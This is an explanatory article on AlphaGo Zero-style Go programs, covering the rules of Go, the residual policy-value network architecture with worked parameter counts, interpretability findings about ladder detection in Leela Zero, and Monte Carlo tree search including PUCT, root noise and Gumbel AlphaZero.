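# AlphaGo Zero–style self-play training and the white-box interpretability of small Go networks

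## The rules of Go and the idea of reading a network from the inside

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go, published by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in October 2017. Its designers gave it the rules and no human games, and it improved by playing against itself. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, including the ones that had beaten the best human players. Its central component is a policy-value network, a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who will win.

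The same training method works at a much smaller scale. A small Go network is a policy-value network with a board, depth or width small enough that researchers can train it on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs) and inspect it closely. This inspection is called white-box interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from the numbers inside it, not only from the moves it outputs. Most published research on the internals of policy-value networks concerns the full-size 19×19 board or related games such as chess, so a finding means little unless the board and network size are stated.

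### Stones, groups and the score

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection (a "point") of a square grid. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The standard board is 19×19, with 361 points, and people often play shorter games on 13×13 or 9×9 boards.

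National rule books differ in detail, and some leave the end of the game for the players to agree on, which is awkward for a program. John Tromp and Bill Taylor's *The game of Go* gives ten short rules that require no agreement, and Go programs commonly use them. The position below illustrates nearly all of them. X is a Black stone, O is a White stone, a dot is an empty point, and it is White's turn.

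```
     A B C D E
 5   . O X . .
 4   O O X X .
 3   O X . X .
 2   . O X . .
 1   . O X . .
```

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which stays on the board or is captured as a unit. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. Black's stones at C5, C4, D4 and D3 make one group with five liberties: D5, E4, E3, D2 and C3. Diagonal contact does not count, so C2 and C1 are a separate group. The lone Black stone at B3 has White on three sides and a single liberty at C3. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which is roughly like check in chess.

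White plays C3. Black stones occupy all four adjacent points, so the new stone initially has no liberties. Under the rules, however, White first removes any Black stones that have none. White therefore captures B3, and the empty point becomes a liberty for C3.

If Black now took C3 back by playing B3, the position in the diagram would return, and the two players could go on recapturing forever. This is called a ko, and the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. Tromp and Taylor's version, which is broader than most, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the game. Black has to play elsewhere first, and can retake afterwards if White leaves the point open.

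Suppose Black plays D2, which joins all the Black stones together, and White fills B3 to finish the ko. White's stones now form one group around two separate holes, A5 and the pair A1–A2. Each hole is an eye. To capture the group Black would have to fill both, but a Black stone on the last point of either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. A group with two eyes is therefore safe for good. (Tromp and Taylor allow a player to make such a suicidal move and lose the stones, unless it repeats a position. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* notes that Go programmers often use a variant that bans suicide.)

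Both players pass. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones enclose. Black has seven stones and seven enclosed points, 14 in all. White has eight stones and three points, 11 in all. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so players usually agree on a komi, a number of points added to White's score. With a komi of 3.5, White would win this game by 14.5 to 14. A komi of 7.5 is common on the full board, and the half point rules out ties.

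Area scoring treats every stone left on the board as alive, even one that human players would consider dead. If White plays a hopeless stone at E3 before the end and Black doesn't capture it, the empty area on the right side touches both colours, so its points count for neither player. Black's score falls from 14 to seven, and White has 12. Human players would agree that the stone is dead and remove it. Eric Jang, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes this as a big difference between how people and programs settle a game, because the program has to play the position out. A network trained under these rules has to learn to capture dead stones before it passes.

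### A ladder, and the stone that breaks it

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly gives atari and the defender has only one way to run each time. It needs more room than a 5×5 board has. On the 7×7 board below, Black starts with stones at B3, C2 and D2 against a White stone at C3. The numbers show the order of play, odd for Black and even for White.

```
      A   B   C   D   E   F   G
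 7    .   .   .   .   .  13  15
 6    .   .   .   .   9  12  14
 5    .   .   .   5   8  10  11
 4    .   .   1   4   6   7   .
 3    .   X   O   2   3   .   .
 2    .   .   X   X   .   .   .
 1    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

Black 1 leaves the White stone one liberty, at D3, and White extends there. The group now has two liberties, D4 and E3. If Black blocked at D4, White could extend to E3 and have three liberties, enough to escape. Black 3 at E3 forces White to D4, where the group again has only two liberties. The pattern repeats with 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and so on along the diagonal. White 14 reaches the right-hand edge with one liberty left, at G7. Black 15 fills it and captures eight stones.

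If White has an extra stone at F6 before the chase begins, moves 1 to 9 go as before, but White 10 at F5 connects to that stone and gives the group three liberties, at G5, G6 and F7. Black can fill only one per turn, so Black can no longer give atari. The stone at F6 is called a ladder breaker. Black is also worse off than before the chase, because the pursuing stones form a staircase with gaps. For instance, White threatens to play D6, which would put the stones at D5 and E6 in atari together. *Day Eight*, a Pandanet lesson for beginners, also describes the defects a failed ladder leaves in the attacker's position.

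So whether Black 1 is a good move depends on a stone some distance away that touches nothing in the fight. On a full board the chase can run for 50 moves or more. Amateurs can read it because nearly every move is forced, and beginners learn ladders early. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, well after many ideas that people find harder.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every position. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular position, so they change when the board does.

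Go networks do most of this arithmetic by convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, typically 3×3. The program centres it on each point of the board in turn, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. Where the filter extends past the edge of the board, the program fills in zeros. For the earlier 5×5 position, an input grid could hold a 1 at each empty point and a 0 everywhere else. A filter with a 1 directly above, below, left and right of its centre, and a 0 in the other five cells, then counts the empty neighbours of each point. Its output is 3 at D3 and 1 at B3, the stone in atari.

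However, this filter would detect atari poorly. Its output at A4 is also 1, even though the group there has two liberties, at A5 and A2. Liberties belong to the whole group, so a network has to pass information along the connected stones, which requires more layers of filters that work on the output of earlier layers.

Each filter outputs another grid the shape of the board, called a channel. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 channels, and a 3×3 filter in the next layer reads all of them, so it needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. Between layers the network usually applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

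MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that this design assumes that the parts of a pattern lie close together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The second assumption suits Go well, since a capture works the same way everywhere on the board. The first suits ladders less well, because a 3×3 filter covers only adjacent points and information therefore moves at most one row and one column per convolution. Black wants to start the ladder at C4. The breaker at F6 is three columns away, so it cannot affect any activation at C4 until the third convolution.

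Training begins with random weights. For each example, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from a target, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to reduce it. Consider a network with a single weight of 0.2 that multiplies an input of 1. If the target is 1, the output of 0.2 gives a squared error of 0.64 and a gradient of 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient by, say, a tenth of its size. The weight rises to 0.36, and the error falls to about 0.41. Training a real network repeats this process many times, adjusting millions of weights at once. Nobody chooses what each filter computes, so researchers have to work out its purpose afterwards.

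### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The AlphaGo that beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first trained on thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that used no human games and started from random play. Its only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions also received hand-made features. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy network, which chose moves, and value network, which predicted the winner. Its search relied on this network's evaluation instead of rollouts, the fast random games that other programs used to estimate who was ahead. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

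The change of input matters most for interpretability. Many Go programs, including the original AlphaGo and the open-source KataGo, use separate code to work out the outcome of ladders and feed it to the network, so finding ladder information inside the network would not be surprising. A network that receives only stones must compute any such information in its own layers.

### Explaining a move from outside and from inside

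Leela Zero is an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero and, like the original, gets no ladder features. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, researchers examined its most capable network, a 19×19 network with 40 residual blocks (groups of convolution layers) of 256 channels each and about 47 million weights. They built 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair held the same ladder, but only one had a breaker. Without running a search, they recorded the probability the network gave to the attacker's next ladder move. The geometric mean was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

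That is a behavioural explanation, because it needs only inputs and outputs. It shows that the breaker changes the network's choice, but not how. The network might trace the diagonal step by step, or it might respond to a cruder cue that happens to accompany breakers on these boards.

The white-box question is where the network records that the ladder is broken. The same researchers found that most of the difference passes through one of the 256 channels, number 118, in the first five blocks. This channel is a grid of numbers whose values differ depending on whether the ladder works.

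In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term mechanistic interpretability for this kind of work, which relates a network's internal mechanisms to its behaviour. They also warn against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network. A channel could track broken ladders without any later layer using that information. Researchers can check for this with causal testing, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as altering an internal signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The claim about channel 118 rests on such a test, in which the researchers copied activations from the broken-ladder board into the network's run on the other board.

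Good play on ordinary boards can hide basic weaknesses. An expert Go player, commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, pointed to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari, meaning it has only one liberty left. The commenter guesses that the network never learned a general method for counting liberties and relies on layered rules of thumb that nearly always work. Players found those failures through behavioural testing, by looking at moves and evaluations, but it is harder to settle from the moves alone whether the guess about rules of thumb is right.

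## Building the residual network with its two heads

Most of the layers in AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network form the trunk, a long series of residual blocks. The trunk's output goes to a policy head, which gives each move a probability, and to a value head, which predicts the game's result for the player to move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) lists the layers one by one, so anyone can rebuild the network at a smaller size.

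### The input planes

The network receives a position as 17 grids of zeros and ones, known as input planes. Eight planes mark the current player's stones in the current position and in each of the seven before it, and eight more mark the opponent's. The last plane is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The input has the shape 19×19×17 on the full board and 9×9×17 on a 9×9 board.

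The input includes earlier positions because of ko. The diagram below shows the 5×5 example from before, just after White played C3 and captured the stone at B3. Black is to move.

```
     A B C D E
 5   . O X . .
 4   O O X X .
 3   O . O X .
 2   . O X . .
 1   . O X . .
```

Black may not retake at B3. But if the same stones had come about in another way, say with White's last move at B1, Black could play B3 and capture. A network that saw only the current stones could not tell these cases apart. The history planes separate them:

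```
 Black's stones now     Black's stones one move ago
     0 0 1 0 0              0 0 1 0 0
     0 0 1 1 0              0 0 1 1 0
     0 0 0 1 0              0 1 0 1 0
     0 0 1 0 0              0 0 1 0 0
     0 0 1 0 0              0 0 1 0 0
```

A filter with a weight of +1 at its centre for the older plane and −1 for the newer one outputs 1 at B3, where a stone has just disappeared, and 0 everywhere else. Later layers must still distinguish a ko from an ordinary capture. Eight positions are too few to show a repetition with a longer cycle, but the network does not have to enforce the rule against repetition because separate code supplies the search with the legal moves.

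The input includes a colour plane because of komi. The stone planes mark stones as the current player's or the opponent's, not as black or white, so the network can use whatever it learns as Black when playing as White. Only komi differs between the two sides, and it is not visible on the board.

This single plane unintentionally caused a slight bias in Black's favour, because convolutions pad the board with zeros beyond its edge. When Black is to move, a filter of nine 1s on the colour plane outputs 9 in the middle of the board, 6 along the sides and 4 in the corners, which maps the edge. When White is to move, the plane is all zeros and the output is 0 everywhere, so the network can locate the edge only from later layers. Leela Zero removed the bias by adding an 18th plane that is all ones when White is to move, so that one of the two colour planes always marks the edge.

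### The first convolution and the residual blocks

The first convolution has 256 filters of size 3×3, each with 3 × 3 × 17 = 153 weights. Its output represents the position as a 19×19×256 array, or 92,416 numbers.

Batch normalisation comes next. During training, it shifts and rescales each channel so that the values have a similar average and spread across batches, which makes deep networks easier to train. After training, the averages stay fixed, so the step only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another before ReLU is applied.

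A residual block takes these 256 channels and applies, in order:

1. a 3×3 convolution with 256 filters
2. batch normalisation
3. ReLU
4. another 3×3 convolution with 256 filters
5. batch normalisation
6. addition of the block's original input
7. ReLU

A residual block with input x outputs ReLU(x + F(x)), where F(x) is the result of the first five steps. Suppose a channel holds 0.8 at D3. If F produces −0.3 there, the block outputs 0.5. If F produces 0, the 0.8 passes through unchanged. If F produces −1, the sum is −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0.

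Each block in a residual network adds a correction to its input, so information is preserved by default, whereas a plain stack of convolutions preserves it only if every layer computes it again. The additions help training because the gradient can reach early layers without passing through every convolution. They also make the network easier to interpret, since a channel can keep the same meaning over many blocks.

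Each block's output has the same shape as its input, so a builder can stack as many blocks as the hardware allows. DeepMind trained versions described as having 20 and 40 blocks, but those figures count the first convolution as a block. The layer list shows 19 or 39 residual blocks, which gives the trunk 39 or 79 convolutions. The trunk contains nearly all of the network's weights. The two convolutions in a 256-channel block together have about 1.18 million weights, so Leela Zero's 40 blocks account for almost all of its 47 million.

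### The policy head and the value head

The policy head begins with two 1×1 filters. Each takes a weighted sum of the 256 channels at a single point, so together they reduce 256 numbers per point to two. After batch normalisation and ReLU, a fully connected layer turns the resulting 722 numbers into 362 scores, one for each point and one for passing. Every output of this layer has its own weight for every input. Softmax then converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If there were only three moves, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

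The value head has one 1×1 filter, which produces one number per point. A fully connected layer combines these into 256 numbers. After a ReLU, a second fully connected layer reduces them to one number, which tanh maps to the range from −1 to +1. Since a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.5 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

| Stage | 19×19 board | 9×9 board |
|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 19×19×17 | 9×9×17 |
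| After the first convolution and after every block | 19×19×256 | 9×9×256 |
| Policy head, after the 1×1 filters | 19×19×2 | 9×9×2 |
| Policy head, output | 362 | 82 |
| Value head, after the 1×1 filter | 19×19×1 | 9×9×1 |
| Value head, hidden layer | 256 | 256 |
| Value head, output | 1 | 1 |

A convolution works on a board of any size, but each weight in a fully connected layer belongs to a particular point, so the fully connected layers in a 9×9 network's heads do not fit a 19×19 board. These position-specific weights also allow the heads to treat different parts of the board differently, and Leela Zero's learned weights show that its heads do this.

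### How far information travels

After the first convolution, an activation depends only on points up to 1 away. Each residual block has two convolutions, which increase this distance by 2, so after n blocks it is 1 + 2n.

Information has to travel one point fewer than the board's width to get from one side to the other. On 5×5 that is 4 points, and two blocks reach 5. A 9×9 board needs four blocks to cover 8 points, and a 19×19 board needs nine to cover 18. For the ladder breaker in the earlier example, the first convolution and one block are enough.

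These minimums show only when one point can affect another, not when the network has made use of the information. A long group can wind around the board, so if the network passes a liberty count from stone to stone, the path may be much longer than the straight line between the group's ends. The fully connected layers take input from the whole board at once, but by then the policy head has only two numbers for each point.

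A trunk that is too shallow can still play well. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a 19×19 network with six blocks of 64 channels that may match or beat many of the project's older 10-block networks, given equal amounts of search. By the formula its convolutions reach only 13 points. The same page warns that it has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once, and that it may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger or when two groups race to capture each other. (KataGo's networks also contain pooling layers, which pass on board-wide averages and maximums. Those carry some information further, but not where on the board it came from.)

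A researcher studying how a network handles distant stones should first check its depth. With one block on a 9×9 board, the network may fail to respond to something on the far side because the trunk's receptive field is too small to reach it, which training can't change.

### A 5×5 network, weight by weight

*AlphaGo Zero–style Go Agent (5×5)*, by nitishpandey04, describes a network trained by self-play on a single GPU and small enough to account for completely. It has four residual blocks of 64 channels. Two blocks would be enough to carry information across the board, so the other two can process that information further.

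The input has only four planes: own stones, opponent's stones, the point that ko forbids, and the colour to move. It includes no history, but the ko plane supplies what AlphaGo Zero's network had to infer from earlier positions. This is enough for the simple ko rule the program uses, which bans only immediate recapture, but would not be enough for Tromp and Taylor's broader rule. If the colour plane is all zeros for one player, this network may also have the asymmetry that Leela Zero removed, in which one player can detect the board's edge more easily than the other. On a 5×5 board, 16 of the 25 points lie on that edge.

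The heads differ slightly from AlphaGo Zero's. The value head starts with eight 1×1 filters in place of one, and its hidden layer has 64 numbers in place of 256. The published total is 314,466 parameters, and the layout reproduces it exactly if the convolutions have no bias terms (constants added to their outputs):

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3×3×4×64 | 2,304 |
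| Eight convolutions in the four blocks | 8×3×3×64×64 | 294,912 |
| 1×1 filters in both heads | 64×2 + 64×8 | 640 |
| Policy head, fully connected layer | 50×26 + 26 | 1,326 |
| Value head, fully connected layers | 200×64 + 64 + 64 + 1 | 12,929 |
| Batch normalisation, learned | 2×586 | 1,172 |
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 2×586 + 11 | 1,183 |
| Total | | 314,466 |

The blocks' convolutions hold 94% of the network's parameters. Their weight count grows with the square of the number of channels, so halving the channels from 64 to 32 would reduce 294,912 weights to 73,728. Board size matters much less because it affects only the fully connected layers. The same design on a 9×9 board would have 355,178 parameters, 13% more, and its four blocks would be just deep enough to reach from one side of the board to the other. The layers listed for AlphaGo Zero's smaller network add up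 to roughly 23 million parameters.

### What the residual blocks and the shared trunk contributed

AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and replaced their plain stacks of 12 convolutions with residual blocks. Silver and colleagues tested all four combinations of separate or merged networks with plain convolutions or residual blocks. They trained each on the last 2 million self-play games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, using the same loss function. They then attached each network to AlphaGo Zero's search and had the programs play one another with five seconds per move.

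Residual blocks improved playing strength by over 600 Elo, and sharing the trunk between the two heads added about another 600. Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games and a 600-point lead about 97%. Residual networks also predicted the moves and results of professional games more accurately. Sharing the trunk improved the predictions of results but made the predictions of moves slightly less accurate. This doesn't necessarily mean the network chose weaker moves, because accuracy was measured by agreement with human professionals.

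The gain from sharing has two causes, according to the paper. One trunk takes less computation than two, so the search can examine more positions in five seconds. Training for both tasks also pushes the network towards a common representation that serves several purposes, which the researchers consider more important. This is plausible, because good moves and likely winners both depend on which groups will survive and who controls which area. In 2017, KataGo's developer, David Wu, trained a small network only to predict human moves, and it developed an internal grid that Go players would recognise as predicted territory. However, the paper's comparison used a time limit, so it does not show how much of the 600 points came from speed and how much from the shared representation.

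The result for residual blocks is also hard to attribute to one cause. The residual trunk had 39 convolutions and the plain one had 12, so the two differed in depth as well as in skip connections. Twelve 3×3 convolutions reach only 12 points, too few to cross a 19×19 board, so some of the gain may have come from the longer reach. Either design would reach across a 5×5 board, so a network that small is unlikely to show the same 600-Elo gain.

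### Designs since AlphaGo Zero

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, kept the residual trunk for years but added pooling layers and hand-made inputs such as liberties. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, a single KataGo network handles many board sizes. In January 2023, the project replaced its residual network with a "nested bottleneck" version (*KataGo v1.12.0 is released!*). Each large block reduces the number of channels, runs smaller residual blocks on the reduced set, and expands the result back to the original number before adding it to the block's input. The first such network, with 18 large blocks, was about as strong as the older 60-block networks and faster to run.

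KataGo made a bigger change in 2026 by adopting transformers. Updates on its training site describe version 1.17.0, released on July 29, as the first official release to support them, and call these models "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". A transformer uses attention, which computes how much weight each point should give every other point and combines their information accordingly. One attention layer can therefore connect opposite corners of the board, so the reach formula no longer applies. The project uploaded its first transformers to the public training run on August 25 and began moving self-play over to them. By mid-November its highest-rated network was a transformer. The ratings compare networks at equal amounts of search, not equal time, which favours larger and slower networks, but the developers reported in September that training problems were probably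 still holding the transformers back.

Other designs, such as ResTNet, combine residual and transformer blocks. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) gives a chess transformer one token, or unit of input, per square, and argues that this makes its internal activity easier to interpret because researchers can assign it to particular squares. A convolutional trunk already has that property, since each activation belongs to one point of the board. Attention adds explicit weights for how much each square draws on every other. In a residual network, researchers have to reconstruct how information travels across the board from many small steps between neighbouring points.

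## Choosing moves with Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo Zero checks the policy head's most probable move with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before choosing what to play. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and counts how often it tries each move. In competitive games, AlphaGo Zero then plays the move that the search tried most often.

### One simulation

The root of the tree is the position on the board, and each branch is a move. For every branch the program stores three numbers:

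- the prior P, which is the probability the policy head gave the move
- the visit count N, which is how many times the search has tried the move
- the mean value Q, which is the average result of those tries, from −1 to +1, for the player making the move

A simulation is one pass from the root to a new position and back. It has four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
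2. **Expand.** It adds that position, with a branch for every legal move. Each new branch starts with N = 0 and Q = 0.
3. **Evaluate.** It runs the network once on the new position. The policy head supplies the priors for the new branches, and the value head supplies a value.
4. **Back up.** It returns to the root along the same path, adding 1 to N on each branch and including the new value in each Q.

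If the new position ends the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the value head's prediction. AlphaGo Zero also rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it, so that errors tied to one orientation of the board would tend to average out.

The value changes sign at every step of the backup, because a position worth +0.5 to the player to move is worth −0.5 to the opponent. Each branch stores the value for the player who chooses that move, so both sides can use the same rule and pick the highest score. Without the sign change, the search would assume that the opponent plays to help. (Eric Jang's explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast uses winning probabilities from 0 to 1, so there the value changes from v to 1 − v.)

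### Which move to try next

The score in the selection step comes from a rule called PUCT:

```
score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)
```

The total counts visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The other term is higher for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, and it grows slowly while the search tries other moves.

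Silver and colleagues tuned their search settings automatically. KataGo uses a constant of 1.1, according to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The example below uses 1.5 and a position with three legal moves, after 16 visits:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.327 | 0.427 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.300 | 0.500 |
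| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.05 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.300 | 0.250 |

The search tries B. Suppose it continues through a reply by the opponent and reaches a new position, which the value head rates at +0.5 for the player to move. That is the player who chose B, so the search adds +0.5 to B's total value and −0.5 to the reply's. B's total rises from 1.0 over five visits to 1.5 over six, so its mean rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The visit counts become 10, 6 and 1.

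B's new score is 0.515 and A's is 0.437, so the next simulation tries B again. If the new position had been worth −0.5, B's mean would have fallen to 0.08 and its score to 0.348, and the search would have gone back to A.

At a newly added position, the total visit count in the formula is zero, so every move scores zero. Adding 1 to the total ranks the moves by their priors instead. The formula also needs a value for untried moves. AlphaGo Zero uses 0, which represents an even game. In a losing position where every tried move averages −0.6, an untried move then looks better than all of them, and the search spreads its visits over too many moves. KataGo starts an untried move at the average value of the current position, minus a penalty that grows with the total prior probability of the moves already tried.

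### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are finished, the program converts the visit counts at the root into the search policy, π. It raises each count to the power 1/τ and divides by the sum, where τ is called the temperature. For visits of 10, 6 and 1:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature near 0, the program plays A, although B has the higher mean value. B's mean depends on only six evaluations, and one more bad result could lower it a lot. If B is better, the search will keep visiting it, and its visit count will overtake A's.

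In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. It used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves, to produce varied positions, and a temperature near 0 after that. In evaluation games, the temperature was near 0 throughout. Thirty moves is a short opening on a 19×19 board, but a 5×5 board has only 25 points, so a small-board program needs a lower cutoff. *Olivaw*, a program for the 8×8 game Othello described in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), samples its first 20 moves from π and then always plays the most visited move.

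After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below the move played and discards the rest. Jang's simpler version starts a new tree every turn.

### Noise at the root

A move with a very low prior may never receive a visit. Since training adjusts the policy head to match the search policy, its prior would then stay low even if the move were good. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

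```
P = 0.75 × (policy head's probability) + 0.25 × η
```

Here η is a random set of probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.03. Such a low α puts most of the noise on a few moves, which differ from draw to draw. If a move has a probability of 0.001 and its share of the noise is 0.6, its prior rises to 0.15 and the search will soon try it. If the move turns out badly, its Q falls and the search can still reject it.

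The right α depends on the number of legal moves. Dividing 1 by the expected sum of the moves' squared shares of the noise gives one measure of how many moves the noise effectively spreads over. With an α of 0.03, this is about 11.5 moves on an empty 19×19 board, which has 362 legal moves including the pass. On an empty 5×5 board it is about 1.7, so nearly all the noise would usually fall on one or two moves.

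*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of the program that also plays chess and shogi. AlphaZero uses an α of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. KataGo recalculates α for each position as 0.03 × 361 divided by the number of legal moves. This makes α about 0.13 on an empty 9×9 board and 0.42 on an empty 5×5 board, where the noise is spread over the equivalent of about eight moves.

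Wu noticed in informal tests that even when noise led the search to try a good move, the search often dropped it if the first evaluation was poor. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits, √(2 × P × total visits), on any root move that has received at least one. With a prior P of 0.15 and 100 total visits, the minimum is between five and six. Most moves tried because of noise are bad, and the network would learn to imitate the extra visits, so KataGo subtracts them from the training target unless the move proved good. When Wu removed both the forced visits and the subtraction from a two-day training run, reaching the same strength on the 19×19 board took about 1.25 times as much training.

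### Why searching improves the policy

The policy head rates a move using only the current position, while the search can play the move and evaluate the positions that follow, which are often easier to evaluate. In the 7×7 ladder described earlier, the policy head must rate Black's first move before the chase has begun. A search that follows the chase to its end evaluates a position in which Black has already captured eight stones.

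Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that the network's evaluation errors also tend to cancel out in MCTS, because Q averages over many positions. Traditional chess programs use minimax, which assumes the best move for each side and passes a single evaluation up to the root. If the network badly overrates one position, minimax may select that mistaken evaluation.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe more precisely what the visit counts converge towards. They show that the visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximises

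```
Σ Q(a) × y(a)  −  λ × KL(P, y)
```

The first part is the average value of a move chosen from y. KL(P, y) measures how far y is from the priors, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. λ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, so the visits stay close to the priors in a short search and depend mainly on the values in a long one. If the mean values in the example stayed at 0.10, 0.25 and −0.05, then after 1,600 simulations A would have about 14% of the visits, B 85% and C 1%. If all three values were equal, the visits would follow the priors.

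### How much strength the search adds

Silver and colleagues entered the fully trained 40-block AlphaGo Zero in a tournament on the 19×19 board. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185 Elo. The raw network, which played its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 with search running on 176 GPUs.

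Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, although a gap that large is extrapolated from games against other opponents. The gap also overstates how much search contributes to a single training example. Each self-play search ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so a five-second search could examine many more positions.

The raw network also gets stronger as training gradually transfers the results of search into its weights. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates a later KataGo network, trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, as competitive with top professionals without any search. Interpreting a network's weights explains how this raw network plays, and whether it has learned to look ahead on its own is a separate question.

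### When the search policy is no better

A search with too few simulations may not reach the positions that show which move is best. Each simulation adds one position to the tree, so the search needs at least 15 simulations along a single line to reach the end of the 7×7 ladder, and in practice many other simulations explore different lines. Visit counts also change slowly. If the search finds a winning continuation for a move only near the end, that move's Q rises at once, but its share of the visits hardly changes.

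A very short search can even make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. A player who picks moves according to the priors scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one always scores 0. PUCT would not try the winning move until its fourth simulation.

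Even a long search can miss a good move if its prior is tiny. Suppose the move's prior is 0.001, c is 1.5 and the best alternative has a mean value of 0.10. The untried move's score is 0.0015 × √(total visits), which stays below 0.10 until the search has made more than 4,400 visits. Root noise can help during self-play, but it applies only to the first move of each continuation, so the search may still miss the opponent's best reply if the policy head gives it a tiny prior.

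More simulations do not necessarily correct the value head's errors. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one position to the next, but if the network misevaluates the same group in every position below a move, the error remains in the average. Suppose B's mean of 0.25 in the example is such an error and B is a losing move. A search of 1,600 simulations would then raise the chance of playing it from 30% to 85%. The search recovers only if it reaches positions where the group has been captured or where the value head evaluates the group correctly.

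### Gumbel AlphaZero and very small searches

Network evaluations make up most of the cost of self-play, so someone with one GPU has good reason to use fewer simulations. Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search for this case. Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, replaces PUCT and Dirichlet noise at the root with the following procedure:

1. Draw a random number for each move from a Gumbel distribution, and add it to the policy head's logit for that move.
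2. Keep the m moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to sampling m different moves according to the policy head's probabilities.
3. Divide the simulations among these candidates in rounds, dropping the worse half after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates there are four rounds, in which each surviving move gets about 3, 6, 12 and then 25 visits.
4. Compare candidates by adding a scaled version of their mean value to the sum from step 1, and choose the highest.

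In the three-move example with two simulations, the winning move is among the two candidates about 49% of the time. When it is, the search finds its value and plays it, which raises the average score from 0.2 for the policy head alone to about 0.49.

Danihelka and colleagues prove that this choice is at least as good on average as the policy head's, provided that the values are correct. Without the value term, step 4 would pick the move with the highest sum of logit and random number, which is equivalent to sampling a move from the policy head's distribution. Adding a term that increases with value can change that choice only to a move of equal or higher value. The proof requires using the same random numbers in both steps, and its guarantee can fail if the value head is misleading.

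Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target. It adds the scaled values to the policy head's original logits and applies softmax, instead of using visit shares, which after two simulations can only be 0, 50% or 100%. It gives unvisited moves an estimate of the policy's average value, so the network does not learn to avoid a move merely because the search did not reach it.

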